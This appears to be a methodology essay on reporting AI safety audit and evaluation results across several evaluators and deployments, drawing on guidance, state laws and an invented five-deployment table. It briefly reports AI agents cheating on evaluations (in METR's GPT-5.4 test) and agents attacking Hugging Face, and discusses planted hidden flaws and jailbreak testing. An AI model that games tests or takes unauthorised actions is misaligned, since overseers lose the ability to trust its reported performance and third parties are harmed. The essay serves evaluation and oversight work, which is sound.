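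The deficiency rate itself is much harder to copy. PCAOB inspectors compare each file with detailed written standards on matters such as sampling and the testing of estimates, but AI auditing has no settled standard of this kind. Two inspectors could read the same audit of a model and disagree about whether 200 attempted jailbreaks were enough, or whether the auditor needed access to the model without its safeguards. Two auditors' rates might therefore differ only because they had different inspectors.

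There are also few AI auditors, and each completes few audits. If an auditor's work is deficient half the time and an inspector checks three of its audits, there is a one in eight chance that all three will pass. Grouping auditors to get a larger sample would bring back the original problem, since one weak auditor among four could determine the group's rate.

Auditors of AI models can be tested on flaws known in advance, which financial inspectors usually can't do. In a typical deficient audit, PCAOB inspectors can't tell from the file whether the accounts contain a serious error. With AI, an organiser can train a model with a hidden flaw, as Anthropic did in its auditing game, and record which auditors find it. This requires no agreed standard of paperwork, although an auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may still miss those that arise by accident.

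## What evaluators should report when organisations differ

AI auditing has no settled standard, but several organisations have proposed what an evaluation report should contain, and Illinois and California have passed laws on AI audits. Most of these texts are about reporting a single evaluation well, and they give much less help to a reader with results from several evaluators or deployments.

### What the guidance asks for

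Canada's principles appear in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches each kind of claim to a suitable harness (OpenAI's word for a scaffold) and to the evidence an evaluator should report. The table also covers the international network's points of agreement (published by UK AISI in February 2026), the network's July guidance, and Burnell's 2023 proposal.

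| Guidance | Uncertainty | Methods | Subgroups | Differences between evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Confidence intervals in almost all reports | Purpose, metric, data, model settings, human checks on automated scores | Describe the languages and users that the test represents | Disclose conflicts of interest |
| UK AISI, for the network | Estimates of uncertainty | A separate description of each evaluation, with enough detail to repeat it | Consider different languages and cultures | Not discussed |
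| NAAIMES | Standard errors or intervals | Full logs, software versions, settings | Measure the parts of a skill separately | Investigate large gaps from published scores |
| OpenAI | State when a score is only a lower bound | Harness, tools, budget, checks for cheating and other distortions | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Burnell | Not discussed | Results for every item | Break results down by features that may affect performance | Not discussed |

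The Canadian principles illustrate uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which they give a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Miller's formula would give 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures match the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and rare events:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike Miller's formula, this one gives a sensible answer when there are no failures. For 0 unsafe responses in 100, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Neither formula accounts for a judge model that is too lenient. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked the automated scores, but does not ask them to widen the interval if those checks find errors.

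The list of methods in OpenAI's playbook would be the most useful for explaining why two evaluators disagree, although it doesn't include sampling error. The playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim. To show the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness. To compare models, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for all of them. To show that safeguards hold, the evaluator should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could carry out. In each case, the report should state the harness and the budget.

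Two institutes could get very different scores for the same model because of their token budgets alone. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test in which performance improved by up to 59% when the UK institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The playbook also asks evaluators to show how confirmed cheating affected the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that involved cheating.

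OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it offers its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Gringras found that a scaffold can help one model and harm another, so Codex CLI could favour OpenAI's models. The playbook also allows a fixed set of several harnesses chosen beforehand, which is safer.

Only NAAIMES tells evaluators what to do when their results differ from someone else's. It advises them to run a small exploratory set of questions, check that the results roughly agree with published scores and investigate any substantial discrepancy. But it suggests using only two to five questions. If a faulty service reduced a model's accuracy from 95% to 80%, the model would still answer all five correctly about a third of the time. Comparing full results would be more informative. Evaluators should also publish the first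 result alongside any corrected one, as the network did for Singapore.

NAAIMES calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep full logs, including those of the judge model. Burnell goes further and wants them to publish the result for each item, except where privacy or practical limits prevent it. He suggests that journals, funders and regulators could encourage or require this. His proposal doesn't cover what to do when two evaluators publish different results for the same item.

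NAAIMES recommends summarising results with a mean for typical performance and a worst-case statistic for risk. This is useful advice for a single test, but the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't explain whether the worst case among several evaluators reflects the system or an unusually strict evaluator.

NIST's contribution, AI 800-2, was still a draft when the network cited it in July 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had opened the draft for comment in January, and the comment period closed on 31 March. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results.

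In a separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how a statistical model can split the variation in scores into its sources and estimate the difficulty of each item. They illustrate the approach with 22 language models on three benchmarks. An analyst could add a term for the evaluator to the statistical model, as long as the evaluators had tested some of the same systems.

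The network's members have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template might not fit tests as different as a multiple-choice quiz and a simulated cyberattack. A few required columns, with room for more detail, would avoid most of that problem.

### What the law requires

The audit provisions in the Illinois law do not require anyone to publish results by deployment, compare auditors or combine audit results, and the legislative digests of California's two laws mention no such requirement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. These three requirements concern the quality of each evaluation, and an evaluator could meet them all without publishing a breakdown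 of results.

Illinois has the most detailed audit rules, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. They apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations.

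The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, and any material deviations;
- the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A reader could therefore collect the published reports and sort them by auditor, although the law doesn't require the state to do so.

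Such a collection would show little about how safe the models are. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. Two developers could both get clean audits even if one had set itself much weaker limits. The law doesn't require confidence intervals, nor does it require auditors to calculate a rate of unsafe behaviour.

The law also makes no provision for reporting results from separate deployments. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a bank's help desk and a hospital's booking service would normally fall under the same report. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries must be machine-readable, which will make them easier to collect but not necessarily comparable.

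The law requires combined results only for incidents. From 2029, an Illinois state agency must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. This provision doesn't require the agency to publish the report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the underlying incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders couldn't break down any totals that became public. The law also doesn't require the agency to state how much each model was in use, and without that figure a total of, for example, six incidents would be hard to interpret.

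California has so far regulated AI auditors more than their results. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), by 2028 the state must set up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models. Each organisation will report annually to a state agency and the legislature. Working groups will help identify standards, so they could still recommend a common format for results.

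CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting any audit covered by the law. The state will publish information that the auditors provide and let people report misconduct. But the audit report goes to the audited company, so a customer will be able to check that an auditor has registered, but not how often its audits find problems. Investors get much more information from the PCAOB's reports on named audit firms.

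### A table for five deployments

The guidance contains most of the elements of a better report, but none of the documents combines them for several units. In this invented example, a company uses the same AI agent in five deployments and wants to know how often the agent takes an unauthorised action. The intervals come from the Wilson formula.

| Deployment | Cases tested | Unsafe rate (95% interval) | Evaluator | Access | Scoring rule | Missing data |
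|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 4,000 | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | Outside firm | Full logs | Any unauthorised action | 40 cases |
| Billing | 2,000 | 1.5% (1.1–2.1%) | Outside firm | Full logs | Any unauthorised action | 10 cases |
| Travel booking | 1,000 | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) | Company's own team | Full logs | Any unauthorised action | 20 cases |
| IT support | 400 | 8.0% (5.7–11.1%) | Outside firm | Full logs | Any unauthorised action | 40 cases |
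| Staff questions | 100 | 0% (0–3.7%) | Company's own team | Final replies only | Complaint from a user | 25 cases |

The case numbers exclude missing cases, for which the evaluator has no usable record. The summary then leaves out the staff-questions deployment, because its evaluator used a different scoring rule and couldn't see the agent's actions:

| Summary of four deployments | Result |
|---|---|
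| Range | 1.0% to 8.0% |
| Between-unit spread (τ) | 3.2 points |
| Worst unit | IT support, 8.0% (5.7–11.1%) |
| Pooled rate | 3.3% (2.5–4.1%), weighted by use: help desk 40%, billing 20%, travel 10%, IT support 30% |

The variance of the four rates is 10.7 and their average squared standard error is 0.5, so τ is √(10.7 − 0.5), or 3.2 points. With four deployments, its 95% interval would run from about 2 to 12 points. The separate rates are more informative than τ in a table this short, but τ would be more useful with 50 deployments.

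The pooled rate comes last because it depends on the choice of weights, which here are each deployment's share of the work. IT support does 30% of the work but supplied only 5% of the test cases. Weighting by test cases would halve the pooled rate to 1.6%, while equal weights would make it 3.1%. If a report gives one of these figures without its weights, readers can't tell what the figure measures.

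The scoring-rule column is necessary because metric names are unreliable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that they use the same labels for different measurements. In one benchmark, a "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information; in another, it measures safety for particular users; in a third, medical safety. Some benchmarks count every successful jailbreak, while others count only distinct strategies or grade the severity of the result. Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with exact definitions of its metrics, its judge and its rules for combining scores.

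The evaluator and access columns should also state who paid for the work and what the developer supplied. In 2026, METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Readers should know that the investigation depended on OpenAI's help and that the investigating model might share blind spots with the attacking one, though neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong.

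Missing cases matter most for the staff-questions deployment, which looks safest. If all 25 of its missing cases were unsafe, its rate would be 20% instead of 0%. IT support's rate could be anywhere from 7.3% to 16.4%, depending on its missing cases. It ranks last among the four deployments in the summary either way, because the highest possible rate for the other three is 3.9%, for travel booking.

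The travel result has a weakness too, because the company's own team may have scored more leniently than the outside firm. The firm could rescore about 100 of the travel logs to find out. Until then, the table at least shows that the two evaluators have no cases in common.

### Confidential results and small groups

Companies can reasonably object that some details would help attackers or reveal business secrets. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding dangerous test questions, jailbreak methods and much of any test set that developers might train on. It would give the public enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes more sensitive material, and the developer the details it needs to fix the system. No column in the table requires an evaluator to publish a jailbreak or a customer's messages, so the objection applies mainly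 to logs and individual test items.

Exceptions for confidentiality should have limits. OpenAI's list of details for future standards is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover almost anything. The Illinois rule is better because it requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years. An evaluator could similarly keep a row in the reporting table for each withheld deployment, with the reason for withholding it, so that readers know how many deployments they can't see.

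Hiding one row may not be enough to keep it secret. Suppose the company publishes everything except IT support's result. Anyone with the other three rates, the pooled rate and the weights can work it out:

(3.3 − 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.0) / 0.3 = 8.0

The company would have to hide another figure, such as the pooled rate or a second row. If it instead leaves IT support out of the summary, the range shrinks to 1.0–2.0% and the most serious problem no longer appears. The report should therefore state which rows the summary includes.

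The same problem arises when a regulator reports on several companies without naming them. If a published total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Illinois's anonymised incident totals could have this problem if they become public, because few developers are large enough to fall under the audit rules and even fewer may have an incident in a given year.

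When there are many companies, a regulator can publish an anonymised distribution. For 40 companies, it might report that half have unsafe rates below 1.5% and four have rates above 6%. This shows the spread, including a group with high rates, without identifying anyone. With five companies, the median and the maximum are each one company's exact result, and people in the industry could probably guess which company. The regulator could then publish only the number of companies that exceed a limit, and tell each company privately where it stands.

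Anonymity withholds information that customers need. An anonymised distribution shows a hospital using the worst company's system that some company has a serious problem, but not that the company is its own supplier. A regulator could balance customers' interests against companies' by announcing beforehand when it will name a company, for example if the company's rate is clearly above the limit and it hasn't fixed the problem within three months. The PCAOB handles its criticisms of firms' quality control in a similar way.

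### Attention to the worst row

If a table has a line for the worst unit, managers and journalists may look at nothing else. That can be unfair, because the worst of many results is partly due to bad luck. Partial pooling helps estimate how much. For IT support, the squared standard error is 1.8 and τ² is 10.2, so the deployment's own result gets a weight of 10.2 / (10.2 + 1.8), or 0.85. Combining that result with the equal-weight average of 3.1% gives an estimate of 7.3% instead of 8.0%. Bad luck therefore probably explains only a small part of IT support's result, though it could explain most of the result for a deployment with 20 cases.

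More troublingly, good testing can make a deployment look bad. An outside firm read the full logs of the IT support deployment and found 32 unsafe cases. Nobody read the logs of the staff-questions deployment, which has a perfect score. If the company punishes the manager with the highest rate of unsafe cases, other managers have a reason to choose weak evaluators or lose records. The company can reduce this incentive by treating a row with poor access or many missing cases as unresolved rather than as a pass.

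Leaving out the worst unit would protect managers from unfair attention, but it would also hide the deployment most in need of repair. Retesting IT support would protect them better, since a result that was mainly bad luck is unlikely to recur.

### One answer from a rule fixed in advance

Many readers have to make a single decision, and a public grade can at least get their attention. The network's members also agree that people without technical training should be able to understand the main findings, and a seven-column table isn't enough for that by itself.

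A decision rule can. Before testing starts, the company might choose a limit of 3% and commit to these steps:

- If the whole interval is below 3%, the deployment continues.
- If the whole interval is above 3%, the deployment stops until the company has fixed the problem.
- If the interval includes 3%, the evaluator tests more cases.
- If the scoring rule or access doesn't meet the agreed standard, the evaluator repeats the test.

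The help desk and billing would continue, and IT support would stop. Travel booking would need more cases because its interval reaches 3.1%. Another 200 cases would be enough if the rate stayed at 2%. The staff-questions deployment would need a new test. An executive can read these decisions in a few seconds, and none of them depends on the pooled rate.

Applying the same rule to a pooled rate would give worse decisions. Weighted by test cases, the pooled rate is 1.6% (interval 1.4–1.9%), so all four deployments would continue, including IT support. Weighted by use, the pooled rate has an interval of 2.5–4.1%, which includes the limit, so the evaluator would run more tests on all four deployments while IT support stayed in operation.

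The company has to fix the rule beforehand because it could otherwise pick the limit, weights or scoring rule that gives the answer it wants. NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice, and its version includes approving a draft report before testing begins. If the report covers several deployments, that draft could contain the empty table, the weights and the decision rule.

The rule should also set a maximum number of extra cases. An evaluator who checks the interval after every batch and stops testing as soon as it falls below 3% will pass too many unsafe deployments. Even without repeated checks, a deployment whose true rate is exactly 3% has about a 2.5% chance of producing a result that halts it, so a company with 40 such deployments should expect to halt about one by chance.

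Statistics can't determine whether 3% is the right limit. An unauthorised action in travel booking may leave someone without a hotel room, while one in IT support may expose every employee's password. The company could reasonably set a lower limit for IT support, as long as it does so before seeing the results.
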